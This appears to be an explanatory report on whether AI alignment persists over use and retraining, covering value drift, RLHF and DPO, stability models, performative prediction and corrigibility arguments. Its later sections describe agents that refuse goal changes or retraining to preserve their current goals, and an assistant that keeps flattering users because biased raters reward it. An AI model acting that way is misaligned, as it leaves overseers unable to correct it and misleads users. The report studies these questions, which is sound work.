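# First-order and second-order value alignment: whether an AI system that does what people want now will keep doing so as it is used and retrained

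## What the two kinds of alignment are, and how an AI system changes

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act in accordance with the preferences, values or intentions of the people it serves. Much of the current work on it concerns large language models, which learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text and which companies then train further to act as assistants. Many tests measure only whether an assistant does what a person wants in a single exchange. They don't measure whether it will still do so after people have used it for months, its developers have retrained it and, in some cases, it has kept notes from earlier conversations.

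*First-order alignment* means that the system's behaviour satisfies the relevant human preferences in the current interaction. *Second-order alignment* means that the system stays in line with those preferences, or returns to them, over repeated interaction and further learning. For example, an assistant shows first-order alignment if it plans a week of cheap dinners when someone asks for them. If it still keeps to the budget six months later, after two rounds of retraining and a hundred stored notes about the household, it has also shown some second-order alignment. *Value drift* is a change over time in what a system's behaviour favours, away from what people want of it, such as a gradual shift towards more expensive ingredients. *Recovery* is a return to aligned behaviour after a departure from it, whether the system corrects itself or someone else corrects it.

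Preferences are only one possible standard for alignment. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) lists intentions, preferences, instructions and values among the goals that researchers have proposed, and chooses values, meaning what people morally ought to do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the preference-based standard for a single person, under which the system should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible, and lists preference change among the standard's known difficulties. The distinction between first-order and second-order alignment still holds if "values" replaces "preferences" in both definitions.

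### Two assistants with the same test score

Two assistants with the same first-order alignment can differ greatly in second-order alignment. For example, two assistants might both start out aligned, and each might depart from what the user wants with probability 1% per turn. The first never returns once it has departed, while the second returns with probability 20% per turn.

The first assistant is still aligned after *n* turns only if it has not slipped on any of them, so the chance is 0.99^*n*, or about 37% after 100 turns. For the second, let *p* be the chance that it is aligned on a given turn. The chance that it is aligned on the next turn is 0.99*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*), because it either was aligned and stayed so, or was misaligned and recovered. This chance levels off when slips and recoveries balance, which happens when 0.01*p* = 0.20(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.20/0.21, or about 95%.

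| Turns | Chance that the assistant that never returns is aligned | Chance that the assistant that returns is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 95.2% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95.2% |

Both assistants score 99% on a test of one fresh turn. Adding a second turn barely helps to tell them apart, because a tester would need about 37,000 two-turn runs of each for the gap between their scores to reach two standard errors. Starting both assistants in the departed state and watching what happens next takes far fewer runs. The first never returns, while the second returns one time in five, so the chance that the second fails to return in any of twenty separate trials is about 1%.

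The example is crude because it treats a system as either aligned or not, assumes the probabilities never change, and does not account for how bad a departure from alignment is.

### Staying, returning and following

Somebody who asks for second-order alignment may be asking for any of three things, and the two assistants help to tell them apart.

One demand is *staying*, which means that the system never departs. Both assistants have the same 37% chance of meeting it over 100 turns. Staying is what matters when a single departure does lasting harm. The second assistant's departures last five turns on average, but if it empties a bank account during one of them, behaving well afterwards does little to repair the harm.

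The two kinds of alignment differ in whether they require a system to return to doing what people want after it has stopped. Requiring a return allows temporary departures, and it is probably the more realistic requirement for most uses of assistants, such as drafts, plans, and code that somebody reads before running it.

*Following* means keeping up when people's wishes legitimately change. Suppose the household with the cheap dinners gives up meat. An assistant that keeps planning beef stew is acting on a preference that nobody holds any more. An assistant with a strong tendency to return might do no better, because it would keep going back to beef after the user pushed it towards lentils. Returning and following can therefore conflict, unless the system, or whoever corrects it, can tell a changed wish from a departure by the system.

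Whether the household's preferences changed legitimately depends on how they changed. The household may have given up meat after reading about farming, or because the assistant had been nudging it that way for months. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences partly through interaction, so checking whether a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot distinguish one that respects its user from one that gets compliance by shaping what the user wants. There is also no agreed formal remedy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight notions of alignment that allow for changing preferences and finds that each either errs towards undesirable influence or is too averse to risk.

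*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), by its own account a highly speculative essay, describes the same tension for whole moralities. If developers align a system to a fixed set of values, they may lock in a mistaken morality, but if they let everything evolve freely, the system may drift away from anything people would recognise as moral. The essay proposes holding a few things fixed, including the conditions people need to keep revising their moral views, and building self-correcting mechanisms around them while the rest changes. In the terms used here, this means staying and returning for a small core and following for everything else.

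### Related names

Neither "first-order alignment" nor "second-order alignment" is a settled term, and no paper appears to have fixed their meanings as a pair. *Maximum Entropy Morality* uses similar wording, but for updates rather than kinds of alignment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that their definitions of value alignment were diverse and often shallow, when they defined it at all. It defines alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents, which is reasonable but leaves no name for alignment at a single moment.

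The closest related term is *alignment stability*, which Seth Herd uses in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) for the question of whether an agent that keeps learning after its release remains aligned. The term suggests staying the same and gives little sense of adapting as people's wishes change, so it could also describe a system that reliably serves wishes people have since dropped.

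*Static* and *dynamic* alignment differ in their target. Some writers call a system statically aligned if it holds to what people wanted when its developers trained it, and dynamically aligned if it goes by what people want now. Philosophers call this the difference between a *de re* and a *de dicto* reading of "what people want". The phrase can refer to particular things, or to whatever fits the description at the time. A dynamically aligned system can still drift, for instance by reading its users' current wishes a little less accurately each month.

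"Static" also has a second meaning. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) calls a model statically aligned if it gives none of the responses on a list of undesirable ones when tested in its current state. The paper uses *post-update alignment* for aligned behaviour that remains after further training has changed the model. "Static" here refers to when the model is tested, not to whose wishes it serves. Post-update alignment is one part of second-order alignment. It does not cover drift within a conversation or through stored notes, or a model's return to alignment after losing it.

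*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) uses a rarer label, "unreflective alignment". Unlike reflective alignment, unreflective alignment is not meant to survive the system's own reflection on its values. Reflection is one way a system might drift, but several of the cases below don't require it.

The terms "first-order" and "second-order" can also be confused with an older distinction in philosophy. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have such a desire a second-order one. Course notes from Pomona College explain his examples. A doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand it has a second-order desire, though he does not want the craving to make him take the drug. A person has what Frankfurt called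 a second-order volition when he wants a certain desire to be the one he acts on. The unwilling addict has one because he craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. A "wanton" has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

In Frankfurt's usage, a second-order want is a want about another want, and a person can have both at the same time. Second-order alignment involves the same preferences as first-order alignment, but over a longer period. A system could have no wants about its wants, or no wants at all, and still be second-order aligned because its developers reliably notice drift and retrain it. A system with a sincere second-order volition to stay aligned might still drift, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug despite wanting not to act on his craving.

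The two subjects overlap when a person's wants conflict. For example, a smoker who wishes he didn't smoke might ask an assistant where to buy cigarettes. It is hard to say which of his wants is the relevant preference. But the question arises in a single exchange, so it belongs to first-order alignment, even though it may sound like a second-order question.

### Three routes of change

A language model's reply depends on its *weights*, the numbers set by training, and its *context*, the text it has in front of it when it replies. Its behaviour can therefore change when either one changes. Herd's list of ways to give a model memory gives three ways this can happen: managing the context, retrieving stored text, and further training.

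The shortest process of change happens within a conversation. The model's weights stay fixed, but each message is added to the context, so later replies depend on earlier exchanges. Developers rely on this effect. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes how a model can use information from its context to get closer to what people intend. The same mechanism can also move a model further from what people intend. Herd mentions reports of models that talked to one another at length and ended up producing radical statements of values, though he says he had neither read deeply into these claims nor reproduced them. The change is lost when the conversation ends, unless it has been saved.

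Stored memory carries information from one session to another. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software keeps a store of past text, looks up the passages that seem relevant to a new request and puts them into the context. The weights again stay the same. OpenAI's ChatGPT has had a memory feature of some kind for years, and the model can add to it without a direct request from the user. In 2025 a commenter under Herd's essay, who writes as Gwern, inferred from a newer version's failures that it used retrieval plus a written summary of the user. It either had a detail from another session or did not, with no fuzzy recall in between, and retraining for each user would have made its recall less clear-cut. This is an outsider's inference, but the reasoning is sound. It matters for drift because a person can read and delete stored text in a way that nobody can with weights.

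Most sentences that a system stores don't change what it favours. A note about which folder a report goes in, for example, makes an agent more useful without changing its aims. Herd worries about an agent that concludes that "people" includes some animals or some AI systems, and stores that belief. Its training to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people would be unchanged, but it would apply that training to a different set of beings, so from the outside its values would seem to have changed. Herd offered this as a possibility. As of April 2025, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning in the way he had in mind.

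The third route is new training, which changes the model's weights. Bakman and colleagues note that models are rarely static in practice, because businesses fine-tune them for particular tasks, developers update them periodically, and some methods adjust the weights while the model is in use. The new weights apply to every later conversation with that version of the model, including conversations on subjects the training didn't cover.

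In this report, an *update* is any lasting change to the system, either new weights from training or new content in its memory. A shift within one conversation is not yet an update, but it can become one if software stores the conversation or developers later train on it. A small departure can therefore become part of the system months later. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal conjecture that enough successive modifications, whether to weights or to memory, will generally misalign a system that began aligned.

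### How post-training shapes an assistant

Post-training is the training after a language model has learned to predict text, and it shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. It exists because predicting text is a poor match for what people need. *Post-Training*, a textbook chapter hosted at Stanford, partly attributes harmful and unhelpful output to this mismatch. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that after its first training, a model may fail to follow instructions because it has not been trained to follow them. Both textbooks describe two kinds of remedy, instruction training and preference training.

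*Supervised fine-tuning* usually comes first. Each example holds a prompt and a desired response, as *What does it mean to align an LLM* explains, and training adjusts the weights to make that response more probable. The data set is much smaller than the original body of text, but according to a textbook chapter from NiuTrans, a model fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs can respond to questions that the pairs did not directly cover. The method is limited because somebody has to write each desired response. This is easy for a recipe, but people often can't put into words what they want when a response calls for tact or a decision about whether to refuse, though they may recognise the better of two answers.

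*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) builds on that ability to compare. People look at two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives a score *r*(*x*, *y*) to a response *y* to a prompt *x*. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that people prefer response *a* to response *b* is

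σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Equal scores give 50%; a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Next comes the *policy*, which is the assistant itself, seen as a rule that assigns each possible response a probability π(*y*|*x*). Training adjusts it to make the average of the following quantity as large as possible:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)).

Here π₀ is the *reference model*, the earlier version to which preference training keeps the new version close, and β sets how strongly it does so. If the policy makes a response ten times as probable as the reference model did, and β is 0.1, that response needs about 0.23 extra points of reward to offset the change. The second term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the *Kullback–Leibler* or *KL penalty*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Developers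 include it because a reward model is an estimate from a limited number of comparisons. Without the penalty, training could lead the policy to responses that score very well but that no person would like.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Digital AI Finance's *Alignment*, a draft textbook chapter, describes the step as a reparameterization. The policy that maximizes the quantity above gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(*y*|*x*) e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore put the log-ratios, which still include the reference model π₀, into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the policy directly on the human comparisons, raising the probability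 of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* observes that both methods assume a reward function models human preferences well. In this basic form, the function has no term for time. It reflects what certain people preferred when they made the comparisons. If they later change their minds, someone has to collect new comparisons and retrain the system.

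The pull towards the reference model does not reliably prevent drift. It acts only during the training run, so it has no effect when a long conversation or a stored note later shifts the assistant's behaviour. It also keeps the model close to the earlier version, including any faults that version had. And if developers use each new version as the reference for the next round of training, small changes in each round can add up to a large one.

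## How stability and recovery are described mathematically

Whether small changes add up to a large one depends on how much of an existing error survives into the next round. A simple model makes this precise. Let *x*(*t*) be the distance between the system's behaviour and what people want after round *t*, counted as positive in one direction and negative in the other. For the assistant that plans cheap dinners, *x* might be the amount by which its weekly menus run over or under the budget. A round can be a turn of conversation, a new batch of stored notes or a retraining. The distance changes by the rule

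*x*(*t*+1) = *a*·*x*(*t*) + noise,

where the noise is a fresh random push each round, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The number *a* is the share of the old error that carries over.

### Drift, return and runaway

If *a* = 1, all of the old error carries over. The random pushes have no preferred direction, but they never fade, so their variances add up. After 100 rounds the variance is 100 and the typical error is its square root, 10. After 400 rounds the typical error is 20.

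If *a* = 0.9, each round removes a tenth of the old error. The variance *V* then follows *V*(*t*+1) = 0.81*V*(*t*) + 1, which levels off at 1/0.19, or about 5.3, so the typical error settles near 2.3. Without further noise, a single error of 10 would fall below 1 within 22 rounds.

If *a* = 1.05, each round increases the error from the previous round by 5%. Even without noise, an error of 1 grows to about 131 in 100 rounds. With noise, a system that starts with no error has a typical error of about 411 by then.

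| Rounds | Typical error, *a* = 0.9 | Typical error, *a* = 1 | Typical error, *a* = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 411 |

The three systems are hard to tell apart after five rounds. As with the two assistants earlier, a tester learns more by starting from a large error. If the error starts at 20, the average after ten rounds is about 7, 20 or 33, depending on the system.

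People's wishes also change. If the target shifts by the same amount *d* every round and *a* = 0.9, the error stops growing when *x* = 0.9*x* + *d*. This gives *x* = 10*d*, so the system lags its target by ten rounds of movement. If a household cuts its weekly food budget by £2 every week, the assistant settles at £20 over budget. Faster correction shortens the lag, to 2*d* at *a* = 0.5. But if the assistant is pulled towards last year's budget instead, as the earlier assistant was pulled back to beef, the gap grows by *d* each round.

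### Fixed points, Lyapunov functions and basins

A *fixed point* is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. Without noise, *x* = 0 is a fixed point for all three values of *a*, so a perfectly aligned system stays perfectly aligned. A fixed point is *stable* if a system that starts close enough to it remains close, and *asymptotically stable* if the system also returns to it. Zero is asymptotically stable at *a* = 0.9 and unstable at *a* = 1.05. At *a* = 1 it is stable but not asymptotically stable, because the effect of a small push neither grows nor fades. If second-order alignment requires a system to return to alignment after a push, it requires something like asymptotic stability.

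One way to prove that a system returns to its fixed point, without tracing its path from every possible start, is to find a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the fixed point, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. At *a* = 0.9 the function *x*² works, because each round multiplies it by 0.81. With noise, the average value of *x*² after the next round is 0.81*x*² + 1, which is smaller than *x*² only if the error is larger than about 2.3. The pull toward the target outweighs the noise only above that size, so the typical error settles near 2.3.

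In these examples the pull is equally strong, in proportion, at every distance. It need not be. Take the rule

*x*(*t*+1) = *x* − 0.5*x*(1 − *x*²),

with no noise. Near zero the bracket is close to 1, and each round removes about half the error. At *x* = 1 the bracket is zero, so nothing changes. Beyond 1 it is negative, and the rule adds to the error. A system that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.81, 0.68, 0.49 and 0.31, and is below 0.1 after six rounds. A system that starts at 1.1 moves to 1.22, 1.51, 2.46 and 8.67, and in the fifth round it reaches about 330.

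The *basin of attraction* of a resting point is the set of starting points from which the system ends up there. Here it is everything between −1 and 1. The endpoints are also fixed points, but they are unstable, because a small distance from either one roughly doubles each round. The function *x*² is still a Lyapunov function, but only inside the basin, where it shrinks each round.

So a tester can infer little about how a system recovers from large errors by watching it recover from small ones. If the system is also subject to random pushes that follow a bell curve, one of them, or a run of them, will eventually move it out of its basin of attraction, though with small pushes this may take too long to matter. Some alignment researchers claim that corrigibility, the disposition to accept and assist correction, has a basin of attraction around it. Whether that helps in practice depends on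 how wide the basin is and how hard training and use push the system.

An *attractor* is a state, or set of states, that a system ends up in from any starting point in the surrounding region, called its basin. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to contrast two aims for alignment research, picturing an AI system's behaviour as a landscape. Negative attractors, such as manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), lie on one side, and rules and compliance requirements act as "repellers" that steer the system away from them. Positive attractors, which are stable patterns of behaviour that help people to flourish, lie on the other side. A wide zone of behaviour that is merely not unsafe lies between the two. The paper suggests that positive attractors could lead models away from sycophancy and similar faults in advance, whereas developers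 now deal with them one by one, sometimes only after the faults have done harm.

The scalar model can express part of this contrast. A system with *a* = 1 that moves between two walls never goes past them, but it wanders freely in between and has no point it returns to. A system with *a* below 1 does have such a point, so it can recover from a push. The landscape in *Positive Alignment* is only a picture. The paper gives no equation for how behaviour moves across it and measures no attractor, basin or trajectory. To find out whether a real model has a positive attractor, researchers would have to push the model away from it by known amounts, as with the starts at 0.9 and 1.1, and record how far the model can go and still come back. Laukkonen and colleagues also want alignment to track users whose needs and values change over time. The attractor then has to move, and the system will lag behind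 it.

### Feedback control

The description so far applies whether the pull comes from the system itself or from people who notice and correct its errors. Engineers study correction from outside as *feedback control*. A controller has a target, a sensor that measures the current state, and a means of correction that it applies in proportion to the gap between the state and the target. In a heating system these are the set temperature, the thermometer and the boiler. For an assistant, the target might be a written specification of how it should behave, the sensor might be a set of tests or human ratings, and the correction might be retraining the assistant or deleting a stored note.

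Suppose the system would drift with *a* = 1 if left alone, and its developers remove a share *k* of the error each round. Then *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*) + noise, which is the earlier model with *a* = 1 − *k*. Removing a tenth of the error gives *a* = 0.9. Developers can even stabilize a system whose error would grow by itself. If *a* = 1.05 without correction, removing 15% of the error each round also gives 0.9. Until the correction stops, both systems look the same from the outside as one that recovers by itself with *a* = 0.9.

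Delay limits how strong the correction can be. Removing half the error each round works well if developers act on up-to-date readings, but it makes the error worse if their readings are five rounds old, because they keep correcting an error that is no longer there. If the error has been 1 for some time when they begin, it falls to zero within two rounds, continues to −2.25, then rises to about 4.6, and the swings keep growing. With a delay of five rounds, *k* must be below about 0.28 for the swings to die out. The limit is 1 for a delay of one round and 2 for no delay.

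A biased sensor makes the system settle in the wrong place. If the sensor reads *x* + *b* when the true error is *x*, the correction stops when the reading reaches zero, which happens at *x* = −*b*. Stronger correction only gets the system there sooner. Suppose the people who rate an assistant's answers reliably mistake flattery for helpfulness. Retraining on their ratings will then keep the assistant flattering and undo any accidental improvement. Judged by those ratings, the system will appear to recover well. Collecting more ratings averages out random mistakes but doesn't remove the bias.

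Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fitted almost exactly this kind of model to conversations with language models. At each turn they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tested model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which was given the user's original goal and served as the reference for correct behaviour. In one task the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal tone, while later messages asked it to be more conversational or to add an anecdote. In another, language models played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence levelled off in both tasks. Restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns of the customer conversations lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model, and raised alignment scores, assigned by another language model, by 16% to 27%.

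Dongre and colleagues read this as evidence of a restoring force, because divergence tended to fall after turns on which it was high. They regressed the change in divergence on its current level and found slopes of −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43 for the three models without reminders. Adding 1 to each slope gives the carry-over *a*, which is 0.04, −0.05 and −0.43. For the first two models, *a* is close to zero, so the divergence on one turn barely predicts the divergence on the next. Independent random scatter around a constant level would give the same result without a restoring force. The fits are therefore better evidence that little drift built up over a few turns than that the models recover from drift.

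The reminders also worked less consistently in the fits than Dongre and colleagues describe. The estimated resting level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. With reminders, the smaller model's slope was −2.44, a carry-over of −1.44. That would mean swings that grow without limit, so the linear model cannot be right in that case. The rewriting task also lasted only eight turns. In it, the first instruction counts as what the user wants, and every later request counts as pressure to depart from it. With a real user, some of those later requests would be changes of mind.

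### When a model changes the data it learns from

A controller usually measures something that exists independently of the last correction, but a retrained model often learns from data that the previous model helped to produce. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges higher interest to those it rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default, and the next model learns from the results. Similarly, text that one version of an assistant writes can end up in the training data of the next, and users' ratings may reflect habits they picked up from the assistant.

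Let θ be the model's parameters and *D*(θ) the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Retraining picks the new parameters with the lowest average loss on *D*(θ), where the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Developers then deploy the new model, which shifts the data again, and the process repeats. A model is *performatively stable* if it is a fixed point of retraining, meaning that retraining on *D*(θ) gives back θ.

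A condition that guarantees retraining will reach a stable point involves three numbers. The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. The *strong convexity* γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The *smoothness* β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, a factor that plays the same role as *a*. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable point. With β = 2 and γ = 1, a sensitivity of 0.3 gives a factor of 0.6, while a sensitivity of 0.6 gives 1.2, so convergence is not guaranteed.

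Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of the guarantee's assumptions fails, there are cases in which retraining never settles. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives an everyday example of a prediction that makes itself wrong. A navigation app recommends a side road after a concert, and so many drivers take it that it jams. If the app retrained on that evening's traffic, it might send everybody down the main road the next time, and then back to the side road. Later work relaxes some of the requirements. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) found that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier versions of the model as well as the latest one. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines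 the shift in the data through the model's predictions rather than its parameters, which suits networks whose loss is not convex in their weights.

A stable point may not have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. When the predicted chance is ½ + θ, the true chance is ½ + μ + εθ. (In the full example, a visible feature of each toss determines whether the bias is towards heads or tails.) Retraining sets θ to μ + εθ, so it settles at μ/(1 − ε), but the loss is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the predicted chance equals the true chance. The loss is lowest at θ ≈ 0.33, where the predicted chance is about 83% and the true chance is about 77%. The average loss is lower there, despite the error, because the higher prediction makes the coin more predictable.

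That result also shows why a system can have a low loss without serving people well. A predictor of human choices could lower its loss by making people more predictable, and a system can do better by changing the preferences it is measured against. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists among its open problems what to reward when a reported probability changes the outcome.

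*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example showing that the stable point can even be the worst point. The data are a single number *z* = εθ, and the loss is −βθ*z* + (γ/2)θ². Minimizing this loss on the data from the last model gives a new θ equal to εβ/γ times the old one, which is the scalar model without noise. Let β = γ = 1, ε = 0.9, and let θ lie between −1 and 1. Each round of retraining then shrinks θ by a tenth, moving it toward zero. But a deployed model's loss on the data it causes is (½ − 0.9)θ², or −0.4θ², which is lowest at θ = 1 or −1 and highest at zero. A developer who started at θ = 1 would have one of the two best models, and every round of retraining would make it worse.

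This happens whenever εβ/γ lies between ½ and 1, where convergence is still guaranteed. Perdomo and colleagues had also proved a bound on the distance between stable and optimal points, but Miller and colleagues point out that in cases like this one the bound is too loose to rule anything out. They compare stable models to an echo chamber, in which people hear their ideas confirmed and can't tell whether those ideas hold up elsewhere.

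Checking that a model is stable is also much easier than checking that it is optimal. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a developer can test stability by retraining one model on its own data and seeing whether it changes. Testing optimality means comparing the model with every other possible model, each on the data it would cause. So if a company finds that its assistant no longer changes much between retrainings, it knows that the process has settled but not whether the resulting model is good.

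### What the models leave out

People want several things from an assistant at once, and one number cannot describe how far it is from all of them. The same mathematics works with several numbers, but an error can then grow before it shrinks. Let *x* be an assistant's error in honesty and *y* its error in tact. Suppose each loses a tenth of its size per round, but the error in tact also adds to the error in honesty, so that *x*(*t*+1) = 0.9*x*(*t*) + *y*(*t*) and *y*(*t*+1) = 0.9*y*(*t*). Starting from *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, the error in honesty climbs to about 3.9 over nine rounds before it starts to fall. Both errors eventually shrink towards zero, but someone who had only measured how fast each fades by itself would not have expected the rise. Combining them into a single distance also requires deciding how much honesty is worth how much tact, and people disagree about that.

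Nobody observes the distance directly. It is estimated from ratings, tests or comparisons with another model, any of which may be biased. Dongre and colleagues say that GPT-4.1 is an imperfect reference and that another could give different estimates. A model could move closer to GPT-4.1 while moving further from what its user wants, and this would count as an improvement on their measure.

Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic form of performative prediction treats the environment as reacting to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. People who have used an assistant for three years are unlikely to react to a new version that way. Extensions in which the response depends on what came before fit assistants better.

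Most importantly, the update rule can change. All the results above assume that *a*, or the map from models to data, stays fixed. But developers switch training methods and data sources, and an agent that writes its own notes affects how it will handle later ones. Suppose a system runs for fifty rounds at *a* = 0.9, and then a new training method raises *a* to 1.05. After another fifty rounds, the typical error is about 44, compared with 2.3 if *a* had stayed at 0.9. Measurements from the first fifty rounds would have given an accurate estimate of *a* but no warning that it would change.

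## The view that good enough alignment maintains itself

An update rule can change for better or worse, and the system itself may influence which happens, for example by writing its own notes, choosing what to practise on or helping engineers build its successor. Some alignment researchers argue that an agent that starts out well enough aligned will use that influence to stay aligned, or to become more so. If they are right, developers only have to get first-order alignment approximately right, and second-order alignment will largely follow.

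### Agents that keep their goals

The oldest argument of this kind comes from Stephen Omohundro, who held in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all agents that plan will protect their utility functions, the rules by which they rank outcomes, from modification. Nick Bostrom later called this tendency "goal-content integrity".

Suppose an assistant ranks plans by how many of a household's dinners stay within budget, and someone offers to make it care about impressive dinners instead. The assistant predicts that 95 of the next 100 dinners will stay within budget if it keeps its goal, and 20 if it accepts the new one. It compares these futures by its current goal, so it refuses. It doesn't need to fear change or be attached to itself to do this, because it evaluates the offer the same way it decides which groceries to buy.

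For such an agent, first-order and second-order alignment are nearly the same. If its goal matches what the household wants today, and nothing can change that goal against the agent's will, the goal will still match next year unless the household changes its mind.

The argument assumes that the agent has one goal that it applies in every situation, including decisions about its own future, and that it can foresee what a change would do to it and block the change. It isn't clear that language models meet these conditions. A model that plans thrifty dinners in one conversation and lavish ones in another has no single goal to defend. Ordinary training changes a model's weights without requiring its consent, so the model can affect the outcome only through its responses. Even an agent with a single goal can make mistakes. If it wants to save money, it might train itself to enjoy hunting for bargains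 and end up buying discounted things nobody needs.

Goal preservation protects bad goals just as well as good ones. In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024), Roger Dearnaley explains that an agent with any self-consistent way of choosing will rank it above every alternative, because the alternatives would sometimes choose differently. The agent will therefore always reject a change to its present goal, even though it would favor the change if it already had the proposed goal, so its verdict is not evidence about which goal is better.

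A perfect goal-preserver has a carry-over of *a* = 1 and no noise, so it keeps whatever error it starts with instead of correcting it. This can be worse than drifting, because the agent has a reason to resist engineers who would remove the error. An assistant that had learned flattery from biased raters would reject retraining by the same reasoning that protected the thrifty dinners. Goal preservation should therefore reassure developers only if they got the goal right the first time.

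### Wanting the approximation to improve

The argument does not apply to an agent whose goal depends on what somebody else wants its goal to be. Omohundro treated this case as somewhat pathological, but Paul Christiano, in *Corrigibility* (2017), expects it to be the normal case for powerful AI.

Christiano uses "corrigible" broadly, for an agent that helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. He thinks an *act-based* agent, which follows its overseer's short-term preferences about what it does, could be corrigible in this sense because the overseer prefers that it stay correctable. Such an agent turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer prefers that, so it needs no special shutdown mechanism. The argument that corrigibility then maintains itself is roughly as follows.

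1. An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences. If it has a distorted copy of what its overseer wants, the distortion will normally persist, or get worse with each copy.
2. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences, which it knows only approximately.
3. Even from a rough approximation, it can tell that the overseer would want the approximation to get better rather than worse.
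4. It therefore favours changes that it expects to bring it, or its successor, closer to what the overseer wants.
5. The successor has the same reason to improve, and a better approximation to start from.
6. A whole neighbourhood of starting points thus leads to the same place, and developers only have to get close enough for the process to begin.

The argument depends most on step 3, which gives a system that knows about an error a reason to shrink it. Goal preservation would leave the error in place. If each new version removed a fifth of the remaining misunderstanding, about 11% of the original would be left after ten versions. Christiano compares the usual picture of alignment to a balance beam that a system could fall off at any moment, and his own to a walk along the bottom of a ravine. The same reasoning applies to a larger system that engineers assemble from many copies of an agent.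 Its values may drift, but it will keep trying to correct the drift unless the drift grows large enough to destroy its corrigibility.

He also argues that getting close enough is not very hard. An agent doesn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that people want a robot to stop when they press the off button, or that they object to being misled. He thinks it is easier to judge whether a plan misleads somebody than to invent a misleading one. He contrasts this agent with one that has its own copy of the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. A slight error in the copy would make that agent and its overseer adversaries.

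The argument shows why a corrigible agent would want to improve, but not how it would know which changes are improvements. It would have to learn that from the overseer, whose errors would mislead it just as a biased sensor misleads a controller.

A commenter on the essay raised a related worry that a series of steps could end in a state everybody would have rejected at the start, even if each step looked preferable once the previous one had been taken. An agent that makes good individual decisions isn't enough to rule this out.

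Christiano calls the argument a simplification and says it is not at all formal. He grants that an agent would not recover from some small changes, and that an agent that *learns* corrigible reasoning can fail in situations unlike its training. He claims that developers can choose designs for which the likely errors are ones the agent would recover from. This is an engineering claim about particular designs, and step 3 alone can't establish it.

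### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge by itself from an agent that follows short-term preferences. His essay series on "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST), which begins with *0. CAST* (2024), proposes that developers aim directly for corrigibility and nothing else.

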